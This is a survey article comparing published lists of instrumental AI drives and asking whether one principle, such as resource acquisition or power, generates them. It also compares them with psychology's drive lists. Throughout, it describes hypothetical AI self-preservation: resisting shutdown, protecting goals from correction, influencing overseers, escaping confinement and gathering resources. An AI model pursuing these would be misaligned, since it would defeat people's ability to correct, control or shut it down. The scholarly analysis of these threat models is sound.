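# Lists of instrumental AI drives and whether one principle generates them

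## What an instrumental drive is, and what it would mean for one principle to generate them

Instrumental convergence is the idea that intelligent agents with very different ultimate aims would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. For example, a system that proves theorems and a system that trades shares both need electricity and computing time, and both fail if somebody switches them off halfway. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) called these shared intermediate aims "drives" in *The Basic AI Drives*. Since then, several authors have drawn up lists of drives, which vary in length and have grown over time. Most include survival, resources and protection of the system's own goals.

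Lists of instrumental AI drives might be like packing lists, which are never complete because somebody can always think of another useful thing to bring. Or a single principle might generate the drives, so that anyone who understood it could work out the items and tell when the list was finished. Deciding between these possibilities requires a few concepts from decision theory (the mathematical study of choice) and a careful definition of "generate."

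### Final and instrumental goals

An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. "Agent" here means any system that chooses actions for their expected effect on a goal, whether or not it is conscious or has feelings.

The usual illustration is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagined one whose only final goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. Its programmers wrote nothing about survival. But a robot that can predict the results of its actions will rank possible futures by the number of wins in them, and a future in which a technician has pulled the plug contains no wins. So the robot has a reason to keep the technician away from the plug. That reason comes entirely from its goal of winning at chess, without which staying switched on would be worth nothing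 to it. Omohundro derived other instrumental goals in the same way. The robot would have a reason to get money, which could buy chess books and tutors. It would also resist a programmer who wanted to add checkers to its goals, because playing checkers would leave less time for chess.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some things would improve an agent's chances of reaching its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, we can infer little about a machine's final goal from its intelligence, but the convergence thesis is supposed to let us predict some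 of what it will pursue.

Bostrom wrote that "several" such instrumental values exist, but the thesis gives no exact number and no test for when the list is complete. It also doesn't cover every agent. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow described an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to develop new technology or hoard resources would delay the delivery.

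Gallow also pointed out that the thesis combines two claims, that certain things would be valuable for an agent to *have* and that it would be rational for the agent to *pursue* them. One can be true without the other. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their plans, yet few people set out to become billionaires, since the attempt would take years and probably fail. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the subject, makes a related point with plane tickets. A $20,000 ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, which beats not going, but nobody should expect the traveller to buy it when another seat is available for $400. An item may therefore belong on a list of things worth having but not on a list of things agents will pursue. Authors do not always make clear which list they are writing.

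Moral and political philosophers reasoned this way before anyone applied the reasoning to computers, as Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* shows. On a common reading of Kant, people have reason to want a world in which others sometimes help, because anyone with limited powers will need help with some goal. John Rawls's "primary goods" are the things a reasonable person would want whatever their idea of a good life. These older arguments led to comforting conclusions about cooperation and justice, while Bostrom's led to an alarming one about machines that gather resources without limit.

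### Expected utility, lotteries and option sets

Phrases such as "improve the chances" and "a wide range of goals" must be quantified before anyone can prove anything about them. The standard model is the expected utility maximiser. Its utility function gives every possible outcome a score, and the maximiser picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average score.

Suppose the chess robot has one game to play, which can end in a win, a draw or a loss. If it plays a sharp opening, it wins with probability 1/2, draws with probability 1/3 and loses with probability 1/6. A probability distribution over final outcomes is called a *lottery*. A cautious opening leads to a different lottery, with a 1/3 chance of winning, 1/2 of drawing and 1/6 of losing. The robot can also resign, which makes a loss certain. If a technician unplugs it before the game, it forfeits, which also counts as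 a loss.

Now compare three versions of the robot, each with a different final goal. The winner values a win at 1, a draw at 1/2 and a loss at 0. The drawer values a draw at 1, the loser values a loss at 1, and both value any other result at 0. The winner's expected utility from the sharp opening is (1/2 × 1) + (1/3 × 1/2) + (1/6 × 0) = 2/3. The other entries are calculated the same way.

| What happens | Win | Draw | Loss | Winner's score | Drawer's score | Loser's score |
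|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp opening | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | **2/3** | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Cautious opening | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 7/12 | **1/2** | 1/6 |
| Resignation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| Unplugged before the game | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three robots would play differently, but the one trying to win and the one trying to draw both do better if they stay switched on. The one trying to lose does equally well either way.

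The reason is that the robot has more options with the plug in. An agent's *option set* is all the lotteries it can bring about from its current situation, taking its later choices into account. With the plug in, the robot's option set contains the first three rows. With the plug out, it contains only a certain loss, which the robot could have had anyway by resigning. No way of scoring wins, draws and losses could make the smaller set better than the larger one, and most ways make it worse. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, built a general theory from comparisons of this kind.

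The example favors the convergence thesis in one respect, because the robot gives up nothing by staying switched on. If it had to fight off the technician, it might damage something it cared about, and whether the fight was worth it would depend on its final goal. This is Gallow's gap between having and pursuing, expressed in terms of scores.

Omohundro expected AI systems to behave like expected utility maximisers because other ways of choosing waste resources. In a 2007 conference talk, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), he described someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel on trips that each seem like an improvement. Omohundro argued that a system able to rewrite itself would look for faults like this and remove them, until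 it behaved like the rational agent of economics textbooks.

Bostrom thought the pressure weaker. An agent that expects nobody to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort. Tarsney adopted the model but called it a substantive assumption, and was sceptical of arguments that optimisation must push every system towards it. So a result about expected utility maximisers applies to a real system only to the extent that the system resembles one, and how closely it does is an empirical question.

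### Why "drive" is a contested word

In the 2007 talk, Omohundro said he chose the word "drives" because these tendencies are analogous to human drives. A person can go hungry for a cause, and an AI system can likewise act against a drive if its top-level goals require it. But doing so has an economic cost, so the system will follow the drive unless it has an incentive not to. In writing, he defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which doesn't mention any inner state.

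Bostrom accepted the underlying idea but objected to the word "drive," which suggests a psychological pull that willpower can sometimes resist, such as hunger or fear. His counterexample was filing a tax return. In a modern society, filing serves most people's final goals because it averts trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want. It is therefore a highly convergent instrumental goal, but we would not say that people have a drive to file their taxes.

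This objection does not apply to Omohundro's definition if it is read strictly, because a tendency can hold by default without any felt urge. But Omohundro himself invited the looser reading when he said that systems with built-in limits on their resource use would still "feel the pressure" to get more.

In psychology, a drive is an internal state that theorists posit to explain why an animal or person acts, and they can posit separate drives for hunger, thirst and curiosity. An instrumental goal needs no internal state of its own. In an example from Arbital's entry, an observer notices that everyone on an aeroplane has bought a ticket and concludes that passengers must have a ticket-buying drive. In fact, they bought tickets because they wanted to be somewhere else. That desire and an ability to plan also explain the early alarm and the packed suitcase. "Convergent instrumental goal" is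 therefore the more neutral term for an item on the lists, and "AI drive" is best kept for Omohundro's own claim about default tendencies.

### What "generate" could mean

Omohundro's 2007 talk contains an early version of the claim that one principle produces the list. He said that having more resources makes an agent better able to do whatever it wants, and that this "generates four classes of subgoals for almost any underlying fundamental goal." "Generates" has three relevant senses, and someone may accept the claim in one sense but reject it in another. The principle could be a shared justification for the drives, a premise from which they can be formally derived, or their common cause.

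A list has a *shared justification* if an author can argue for every item from the same premise. This is the easiest standard to meet, and it can become empty. "It helps with most final goals" is true of every convergent instrumental goal, but because that is the criterion for being on the list, it doesn't predict which goals will meet it. The premise needs some content of its own. Omohundro's premise about resources has such content, but it fits his list imperfectly. He argued for survival on the grounds that a dead agent's goals go unmet, and for protecting the utility function on the grounds that an agent with altered goals would act badly by the standard of its current ones. Both arguments can be made without mentioning resources.

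*Formal derivation* is a stricter standard, requiring every item to follow from one theorem. This makes the assumptions explicit. But a theorem about option sets applies to survival only after someone has translated "survival" into a statement about option sets, and critics can accept the proof while disputing the translation. In the chess example, the translation assumed that resigning and being unplugged are equivalent, but a robot that cared about its reputation might distinguish between them.

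In the third sense, *common cause*, one mechanism inside a system produces the behaviour under every heading on the list. The clearest case would be an agent that plans towards a final goal, since the same planning would lead it to guard its plug, gather money and protect its goals. Chess programs show how such an agent would differ from one with a separate mechanism for each item. A strong program usually defends its pawns, and a spectator might credit it with a pawn-protecting drive, but it gives up a pawn when doing so leads to checkmate. A program with a separate mechanism for protecting pawns would be less likely to make that sacrifice, or would never make it. Likewise, a planning robot should stop guarding its plug once it learns that a shutdown tonight means more wins next week, whereas a robot with a separate drive to stay on would keep guarding it.

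Human motives show that the drives on a list can share a justification without sharing a cause. The same premise justifies hunger, fear of injury and curiosity: a creature that eats, avoids injury and learns about its surroundings is better able to do almost anything, including leave descendants. A pure planner would not need any of these as separate motives. It would eat when it needed energy and look things up when the facts were worth the effort. Humans, as Arbital's entry notes, have a separate curiosity drive and do not value information only as a means to something else. For example, people finish crosswords whose answers they will never use. Natural selection shaped all three motives, but it acted from outside the individual, over many generations, and left each person with several mechanisms where a planner would have one.

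AI systems could turn out the same way, because training also shapes them from outside. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, distinguished two origins for behaviour that looks instrumental. Sometimes the end that designers impose on a system makes certain conditions necessary, as a system must be running to win at chess. In other cases, training methods, user inputs and the deployment setting happen to combine to produce similar behaviour that the end doesn't require. Seeing a system resist shutdown does not show which origin the behaviour has. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) scored the language model OLMo-3 on a benchmark of such behaviours and warned that a positive score does not establish a matching goal inside the model.

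One principle may therefore generate the drives in one sense but not in another. For example, a theorem might derive every drive on a list for ideal agents, while the systems that companies build acquire each drive separately or acquire only some of them.

There are three views of the lists. The open-list view holds that they catalogue the useful intermediate goals people have noticed so far, and that no principle determines where the list ends. The one-principle view holds that the items are all cases of a single thing, usually power. Tarsney thought one could argue that every plausible convergent goal is a form of power or contributes to it, though he did not make the argument himself. The several-principles view holds that a few distinct principles generate the drives and that part of the traditional list has no support. Gallow reached roughly this view after finding three separate biases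 in the choices of agents with randomly selected desires, but no bias towards most of what Bostrom had listed.

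## How the lists grew from four drives to dozens of strategies

Omohundro's first list had four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. He presented it in his 2007 conference talk and in the paper behind the talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007). Later lists are much longer, and one runs to 70 lines. Some of that growth came from new ideas, but much of it came from splitting old entries or moving them under new headings.

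### Omohundro's drives

Efficiency means getting more out of the same resources. In the talk, Omohundro illustrated it with the human body. If a slightly larger heart would help a person more than slightly larger lungs, the body should shift space from lungs to heart until a little more space would help equally in either. He called this the resource balance principle, and he expected a self-improving machine to apply it to its memory, code and hardware. The machine would also compress its data and have a reason to rebuild itself from atomically precise parts.

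Omohundro's self-preservation drive included protecting the utility function as well as staying switched on. He suggested that a system might lock copies of it in safe places. He said the drive to acquire resources was behind most of the scary scenarios. For example, a chess machine with a long time horizon would have a reason to build a spaceship, because most matter and energy is in space.

Creativity, the last drive on the 2007 list, was the search for new subgoals that would increase the system's utility. Omohundro thought it pushed in a more human direction than the other three drives, and that music and poetry could arise from it. It is an odd entry for a list of subgoals because the search may find some that nobody has listed, which makes it close to a placeholder for whatever Omohundro had not thought of.

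By the end of November 2007, Omohundro had posted a longer list in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in print the following February. In the abstract, he wrote that advanced systems will model themselves and improve themselves, clarify their goals and express them as utility functions, and try to approximate rational economic behaviour. He added that they will protect their utility functions from modification and their systems for measuring utility from corruption, and that they will protect themselves, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently. Counting every item separately gives ten drives, but the AI researcher Mark Waser counted six in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* (2014).

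The list grew partly because its subject changed. The earlier paper was about self-improving systems, and before introducing any drives, Omohundro argued that self-improvement would make these systems rational. *The Basic AI Drives* was about advanced AI systems "of any design". Self-improvement and rationality were no longer part of the set-up, so he had to argue for them, and they became entries on the list.

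In a March 2008 talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro argued that a system has a strong reason to improve itself, because making its algorithms more efficient helps it perform better for the rest of its existence. But if it accidentally alters its goals while doing so, it will act against its present goals for just as long. So it has a reason to study its own workings and write down exactly what its goals are before changing anything.

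The entry on measuring utility dealt with a different danger, that a system might falsify its own measure of success. A chess robot might count its wins in an internal register. If its utility function rewards a high number in the register, the robot can increase the number without playing chess. Omohundro compared this to laboratory rats that pressed a button to stimulate their pleasure centres and refused food. If the utility function instead rewards winning actual games, the robot gains nothing from a false count.

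Omohundro also described three cases in which a system would want to change its utility function. The function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the system for every moment in which its stored utility function has the value zero. Storing the function might take so many resources that the system would do better to delete parts it never expected to use. Or the system might deter an enemy by giving itself a real desire for revenge and letting the enemy see it. He found this last case the most interesting and credited it to the researcher Carl Shulman.

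Creativity had no entry of its own in the 2008 abstract or the 2013 version. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro sorted the drives into four clusters: self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. Each cluster holds several narrower drives. Self-protection includes protecting the utility function and making copies of oneself, so that the loss of one copy matters less. Resource acquisition includes exploration, since a system has to find resources before it can use them, and the first to reach a region can keep others out. Self-improvement includes self-modelling, explicit goals and rationality.

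The 2013 version also lists more exceptions to goal protection. A very poor system might accept payment for adding a marketer's products to its goals. A defeated military system would rather have its goals partly changed than be destroyed. A criminal system might agree to value obeying the law if that kept it out of prison.

Omohundro used other groupings in the same period:

- The abstract of a 2012 book chapter, on the website of his company Self-Aware Systems, has six drives, with replication and goal preservation listed separately from self-protection.
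- The abstract of *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro, 2013) has four: self-protection, resource acquisition, replication and efficiency.
- The slides for a talk of the same name, Self-Aware Systems' *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2014), have six again, with replication now called reproduction.
- Another talk abstract from Self-Aware Systems has four, but self-improvement takes the place of efficiency.

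All of these list replication as a separate drive, but *Rational agents have universal drives* treats it as one form of self-protection. That post is partly an excerpt from the 2013 paper, so Omohundro had only grouped replication differently, not changed his mind about it. The number of drives on a list is therefore a poor guide to how many distinct ideas it contains.

### Bostrom's five values and their exceptions

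Bostrom's 2012 list has five entries: self-preservation, goal-content integrity, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. Bostrom called them categories in which convergent values may be found, so each can hold more than one value. Rationality became part of cognitive enhancement, and efficiency became part of technological perfection. The list has no entry for protecting the measurement of utility.

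He argued for self-preservation on the grounds that an agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve that goal if it still exists then. The argument applies only to goals that extend into the future. It also may not give software a reason to preserve any particular copy of itself, because software can move between machines and make exact duplicates. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds that if two AI systems have the same goal, the weaker one might destroy itself to leave the stronger one in control.

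Goal-content integrity is Bostrom's name for goal preservation. An agent is more likely to work towards its present final goals in the future if it still has them. He considered this more fundamental than survival in one sense, since for software that swaps bodies and memories, the continuity of its goals may be a large part of what survival means. But he listed four reasons why an agent might change its own final goals:

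- **Signalling.** If others can see an agent's goals, it may gain by adopting new ones. For example, an agent that makes promise-keeping a final goal, and lets others verify this, can strike deals that nobody would otherwise trust it to honour.
- **Other agents' preferences.** Others may care what the agent's goals are, and it may have a reason to satisfy or frustrate them.
- **Preferences about its own goals.** It may already want to become, say, an agent that is motivated by compassion.
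- **Storage costs.** Part of a utility function may take up more memory than it is worth.

Two of these overlap with Omohundro's exceptions. Storage costs appear in both lists, and his revenge case is a form of signalling.

Cognitive enhancement helps because better reasoning leads to better decisions, and Bostrom thought that agents would value many kinds of information for the same reason. In formal models, the value of a piece of information is the expected value of the best decision with it minus the expected value of the best decision without it. This value is never negative, because an agent can ignore what it has learned, but it can be zero, as when a chess robot learns its opponent's favourite opening and would have played the same moves anyway.

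The model assumes that the agent places no final value on knowledge or ignorance and that other agents cannot see into its mind. Bostrom noted that both assumptions often fail. Thinking and learning also use resources, and an agent with access to reliable experts may need little knowledge of its own. His example was the sea squirt, which swims around as a larva until it finds a rock, attaches itself to it permanently and then digests part of its own brain. By contrast, an agent with very ambitious goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence would value cognitive enhancement extremely highly.

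Technological perfection means finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values. It overlaps with cognitive enhancement, since Bostrom's first example, faster algorithms for the agent's own mind, would fit just as well there. His exceptions include technologies that take too many resources to develop, learn to use or integrate with existing tools. A technology can also help one agent and harm another. Handloom weavers, for example, may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose mechanized looms, which made their skills obsolete.

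Bostrom thought the case for developing technology was strongest for a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals that can decide what happens everywhere. Even a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped if it had no use for it, thought it would take too many resources, valued abstaining from it, or had made a binding commitment not to develop it. It might also fear that the technology would help rebels if its own control weakened.

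Bostrom wrote that agents seek resources "for much the same reasons as technological perfection", because resources and better technology both make physical construction easier. He expected a singleton with advanced technology to want a very large amount of resources. Self-reproducing spacecraft would let it collect distant matter with little effort, since it would have to build and launch only one. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use the extra matter for computers and defences. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recheck its count, but only if checking didn't require giving up anything it cared about.

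The exceptions apply to agents in weaker positions. An agent without cheap spaceflight may find that more resources aren't worth the investment. A latecomer may find that others have already taken everything within reach. Bostrom added that rivals of similar power complicate the reasons on his list "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend", which might qualify his examples in important ways. He was therefore more confident about a single dominant agent than about a world with several strong ones.

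In his conclusion, he adds that an agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi would often have a reason to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goals. He doesn't give this aim its own entry, but later authors added it to the list.

### Yudkowsky's nested list

The longest list is on Arbital, in an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Convergent instrumental strategies* starts with an organization that believes it has built an AI to carry out some sensible task. Because of an obscure error, the AI's real goal has become attached to a small area of computer memory that was supposed to record how well it was doing. Its goal is now to fill as much matter as possible with copies of a particular memory pattern. Almost any other pattern would require the same plans, so a strategy is a candidate for the list if it doesn't depend on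 this particular pattern.

A candidate also has to be the best available option, which rules out the $20,000 plane ticket when there is one for $400. This is stricter than Bostrom's thesis, which requires only that having something would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal.

The list has three headings, with 18 lines under material resources, 16 under cognition and 36 under early-phase growth, counting notes and conditions. It is therefore shorter at the top level than Omohundro's 2007 list, and most of its length comes from the detail under each heading.

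For example, an agent that uses resources in repetitive ways should have factories. If different products share manufacturing steps, the factories should be general-purpose, and the agent should perfect their technology. Once the best layout stops changing, the agent should build it to last. Yudkowsky remarked that we would recognize strong, rigid pipes as a sign of intelligence even if we didn't know what flowed through them. One could extend the list to valves and maintenance schedules, and the method gives no rule for where to stop.

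The lower entries also suit fewer goals. An agent that values paperclips wherever they are would settle distant galaxies and make paperclips there, while one that cares about a single region of space would ship the matter home. Spreading quickly is convergent for both, but their plans differ one level down. A list can therefore grow by adding entries that apply to a narrower range of agents. An entry that begins with "if the goal is spatially local" already covers less than Bostrom's "wide range of final goals".

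Tarsney later gave a formal definition of a convergent instrumental goal. In its weakest form, such a goal is any ranking of possible positions where a random agent, choosing between two of them, is at least as likely to pick the higher-ranked one. Part of such a ranking also meets the definition, so this definition, too, puts no limit on the number of entries in a list.

The entries under early-phase growth cover the period when people could still stop the AI. They concern keeping its goals unedited, avoiding shutdown and opposition, influencing the people in charge, and gaining access to the world outside a confined environment. These entries make up more than half of the list, although an agent that nobody could stop would need few of them. Yudkowsky noted that an AI is much less likely to be efficient at this stage. This weakens the case for including them, because the rule for inclusion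 assumes that the agent finds the best strategy.

The page also lists seven rejected candidates. Three are reasons to keep humans around: their DNA and culture contain knowledge, they might later contribute to paperclip science, and the AI already has enough resources for everything else. Another is preserving local life to trade with it. The remaining three are exploring varied conscious experiences out of curiosity, creating minds with other goals because exact copying is too hard, and realizing that some other activity is more rewarding than making paperclips.

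These rejections show that the list leaves out some things that might be useful. Humans might well contribute something to paperclip science, but under Yudkowsky's rule that isn't enough if the AI could get more paperclips by using the same matter differently. Whether it could depends on facts about humans and technology, which the rule does not include.

Shorter versions of the list were still open-ended. In a 2016 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan quoted Yudkowsky's summary of what paperclip maximizers want. The summary lists self-improvement, technology, resources and several ways of handling programmers, and ends with "etcetera".

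### Cooperation, power and other additions

In 2014, members of an online reading group for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* noticed that his list had little about dealing with other agents. They suggested that an agent could create or protect others that share its values, or win over existing agents. It could also trade, which would give it a reason to collect money, influence and anything else that others want, even if it had no use for them itself. Bostrom's list probably had little about this because he was thinking of a singleton, which has nobody to trade with.

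Waser had gone further and included community among seven instrumental subgoals. The others were self-improvement, rationality or integrity, preventing counterfeit utility, survival, efficiency in acquiring and using resources, and reproduction. The first five of these are close to Omohundro's. Waser mainly disagreed with Omohundro's warning that AI systems would behave like human sociopaths when they pursued resources. Waser argued that any intelligence with enough foresight would realize that ignoring others' interests works only until they retaliate.

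Waser also reported an objection from Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman that the AI may be so powerful that the villagers can't threaten it. In response, Waser claimed that many diverse agents eventually outperform a single enormous one, so even an unthreatened AI would in time do better by being sociable. But Waser conceded that this view was far from a consensus, and that a badly designed AI could behave like a sociopath for long enough to cause serious trouble.

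Cooperation has a weaker claim to a place on the list than resources do, because a self-sufficient agent still needs energy but may not need partners. The same objection applies, though, to the entries about avoiding opposition that Yudkowsky does include. Whether an agent needs to cooperate or avoid opposition depends on how strong it is compared with everyone else, so an author who imagines a weak AI among strong humans will list different strategies from one who imagines a singleton.

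Information has been on the lists for longer, but under different headings. Bostrom put it under cognitive enhancement and Yudkowsky under cognition, while Omohundro's 2013 version has it under resource acquisition, as something a system might get by trading or spying.

Power and open options became separate terms more recently. In a survey of the literature, Fourie described power-seeking as an umbrella term for efforts to gain and keep influence over the environment, including keeping options open. But *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) lists power as one of five items, alongside resource accumulation, self-preservation, intelligence and the elimination of obstacles. Eliminating obstacles resembles the aim that Bostrom mentioned only in his conclusion. The list omits goal preservation, which Bostrom had thought more fundamental than survival.

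Fourie's survey also shows how a list can grow through relabelling. It lists "utility function preservation" and "goal content integrity" as two goals, though these are Omohundro's and Bostrom's terms for nearly the same thing. Fourie treats copying oneself, deception and avoiding shutdown as mechanisms for pursuing instrumental goals, whereas other authors list some of these as goals.

The table below compares eight of the lists. "Yes" means an item has its own entry or heading. Otherwise, the cell shows where the author put the item, or a dash if it has no clear place.

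| Item | Omohundro, 2007 | Omohundro, 2008 | Bostrom, 2012 | Omohundro, 2013 | Waser, 2014 | Arbital, undated | Fourie, 2025 | *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Early growth | Yes | Yes |
| Goal preservation | Survival | Yes | Yes | Survival | – | Early growth | Yes, twice | – |
| Accurate measurement of utility | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
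| Resources | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Efficiency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Efficiency | Yes | Yes | Technology | Yes | Yes | Cognition | – | – |
| Better technology | Efficiency | – | Yes | Resources | – | Resources | Yes | – |
| Self-improvement or intelligence | Premise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rationality | Premise | Yes | Cognitive enhancement | Self-improvement | Yes | – | – | – |
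| Creativity | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Replication | Survival | – | Resources | Survival | Yes | Resources | Mechanism | – |
| Information | – | – | Cognitive enhancement | Resources | – | Cognition | – | – |
| Community | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Removing rivals or threats | – | – | Conclusion only | Survival | – | Resources | – | Yes |
| Power | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
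| Open options | – | – | – | – | – | – | Power | – |

Survival and resources appear in every column, and self-improvement is missing only where Omohundro assumed it from the start. Authors agree much less about the rest.

### What the authors offered as a common source

Omohundro's 2013 proposal is the most explicit. It starts from the premise that most goals require physical and computational resources. Since more resources usually allow a better outcome, a system that maximizes expected utility will form subgoals related to resources.

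Omohundro had already stated the physical half of this premise in his 2007 talk. He said that everything a system does uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). He borrowed an old joke that programmers are devices for converting pizza into code, and described rational systems as devices for converting resources into expected utility.

Taken literally, that description accounts for much of the list. The owner of any converter can get more out of it by feeding it more (resource acquisition), wasting less (efficiency) or redesigning it (self-improvement). The description also covers rationality. Omohundro defined a vulnerability as something that burns up a system's resources without benefiting the system, so a system that removes its own irrationalities saves resources.

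Self-protection and goal preservation are harder to fit in, since the arguments for them don't depend on resources. Goal preservation fits worst. If a programmer adds checkers to the chess robot's goals, the robot keeps the same computers, money and electricity, but they may no longer all go towards chess.

Yudkowsky attributed convergence to skill. Arbital's entry on instrumental convergence compares two very strong chess engines, which are likely to solve a problem the same way, with two weak ones, whose quirks may lead them to different moves. As agents get better at finding the best route to their goals, fewer of their differences come from mistakes. This helps explain why capable agents might choose the same strategy, but not which one they will choose.

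Readers of *Superintelligence* proposed a formula that covers all five of Bostrom's values: cause your goals to control more resources. An agent that protects itself and its goals keeps at least one agent working for those goals. Technology and resource acquisition give that agent more to work with, and cognitive enhancement helps it use what it has. The formula also led them to candidates Bostrom had left out, such as making allies and trading. But it covers all these by combining two requirements, that some agent keeps the goals and that this agent has resources, and either can be met without the other.

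## The case for an open list: the parallel with drive lists in psychology

Psychologists listed drives long before anyone listed them for AI, and their lists also grew. One theory started with a few bodily needs, and by the 1950s it also included drives to explore, to look and to handle things. Some psychologists took this growth as a sign that the method was faulty. Nobody appears to have compared these lists with lists of AI drives in print, although Omohundro chose the word "drives" by analogy with human ones. If the AI lists grew for the same reasons, there may be no principle that generates them.

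### Hull's short list

The American psychologist Robert Woodworth brought the word "drive" into psychology in 1918. He said he took it from mechanics, where a machine's drive "is the supply of energy that puts it in motion" (quoted in Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019, *A History of Human Motivation Theories*).

Clark Hull built the best-known theory on this idea, and according to Psych Web's *competence motivation*, it dominated the psychology of motivation in the late 1930s and the 1940s. Hull started from four bodily needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. An unmet need puts the animal in a state of tension, called a drive. Whatever the animal does just before the tension falls becomes more likely the next time. For example, a hungry rat in a maze happens to turn left and finds food. Its hunger drops, and after a few repetitions turning left becomes a habit.

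Animals and people do many things that don't directly satisfy a bodily need. Hull explained such behavior by secondary reinforcement. If a click regularly comes just before food, the click itself becomes rewarding, and a rat will work to hear it. The effect fades unless food follows the click from time to time. A secondary reinforcer loosely resembles an instrumental goal, since both get their value from something else, but Hull's rat repeats what has worked before and doesn't plan.

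Even Hull's theory left the number of drives unclear. Young and Brown explain in *Drives* that Hull had one general drive that energized all of an animal's habits, plus separate internal stimuli that steered it towards food or water. One could therefore count either a single drive with several sources or several drives. The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb compared the theory to a car whose engine is separate from its steering, except that an animal may have several engines. In *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)* (1955), he added that once psychologists started listing separate drives, "it is hard to avoid five," with the maternal drive as his fifth.

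### Animals that worked without a bodily reward

Hull's theory had trouble explaining why animals made efforts that satisfied no bodily need. In an early example from 1930, Henry Nissen found that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar maze. The shock should have increased the rats' tension, and nothing on the other side reduced it.

In 1950, Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer gave rhesus monkeys mechanical puzzles, and the monkeys learned to solve them without any food reward. The experimenters attributed this to a "manipulation drive", a term they used in their paper's title. In a later experiment, other monkeys were given a board with pairs of screw eyes, each pair having a red one that came out easily and a green one that was fixed. Within a few sessions the monkeys were reaching for the red ones and mostly ignoring the green, though their only reward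 was to hold a screw eye for several seconds. In *Stimulation Drives*, a survey of this research, Robert A. Butler reported that monkeys would keep handling such devices throughout a ten-hour session.

In 1953, Butler showed that monkeys would learn to solve discrimination problems when the only reward was a view of their surroundings. In one study of this kind, they learned to tell yellow from blue. Monkeys would also hold open a spring-loaded door for several hours a day, day after day, if there was something lively to see behind it. According to a caption in Macmillan's textbook *Brain Maintenance*, a toy train was a stronger incentive than a bowl of fruit, the opposite of what one would expect from a theory based on hunger.

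Sounds also worked as a reward. Experimenters put a monkey alone in a box with two levers, one of which played 12 seconds of noise from the room where the rest of the colony lived. The monkeys preferred that lever, and when the experimenters swapped the levers' effects, the monkeys switched levers.

K. C. Montgomery let rats whose bodily needs were already satisfied choose between exploring a maze and going back to their nest, and they preferred to explore. Rats also learned to tell bright from dark when each correct choice earned them 60 seconds in a maze with many compartments. Hebb described unpublished work at McGill University by Mahut and Havelka, who offered rats a short, direct path to food and a longer, variable one on which they had to search for it. The rats very often took the longer path. This result is especially hard to explain with Hull's theory, because both paths led to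 food and the rats often chose the one that delayed it.

People behaved in much the same way. Bexton, Heron and Scott paid Canadian college students $20 a day, far more than they could have earned elsewhere, to see, hear, touch and do almost nothing. The students were content for four to eight hours, then increasingly miserable. Some could ask for a recording of a talk for six-year-olds on the dangers of alcohol, and a student might request it 15 to 20 times in 30 hours. One student who really needed the money left for a hard labour job that paid $7 or $8 a day.

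### A new drive for each finding

Supporters of Hull first tried to explain these results with the drives they already recognized. Some suggested that new things frighten animals, which then explore to relieve the fear. But Montgomery found that frightened rats explored less, and Harlow reported that monkeys facing new objects usually looked excited rather than afraid.

Another suggestion was that animals explore because exploring has led them to food in the past, an example of secondary reinforcement. However, infant monkeys start handling objects in the first few days of life, and by two or three months they learn simple problems for the chance to do so. By then they have had little opportunity to learn that exploring leads to food. On this account, exploration should also have faded when no food followed, but it faded very slowly.

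Psychologists proposed new drives, including Montgomery's exploratory drive, Butler's visual-exploration drive, Harlow's manipulation drive and, later, a drive to avoid boredom. Ryan and colleagues call this practice "drive naming" and criticize it as ad hoc and unparsimonious. It also changed the meaning of "drive", because Hull's drives came from deficits in the body's tissues and the new ones did not.

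Psychologists also disagreed about how many drives they had found. Hebb thought one curiosity drive, defined a little broadly, could cover exploring, looking and handling. He warned that "we must not multiply drives beyond reason."

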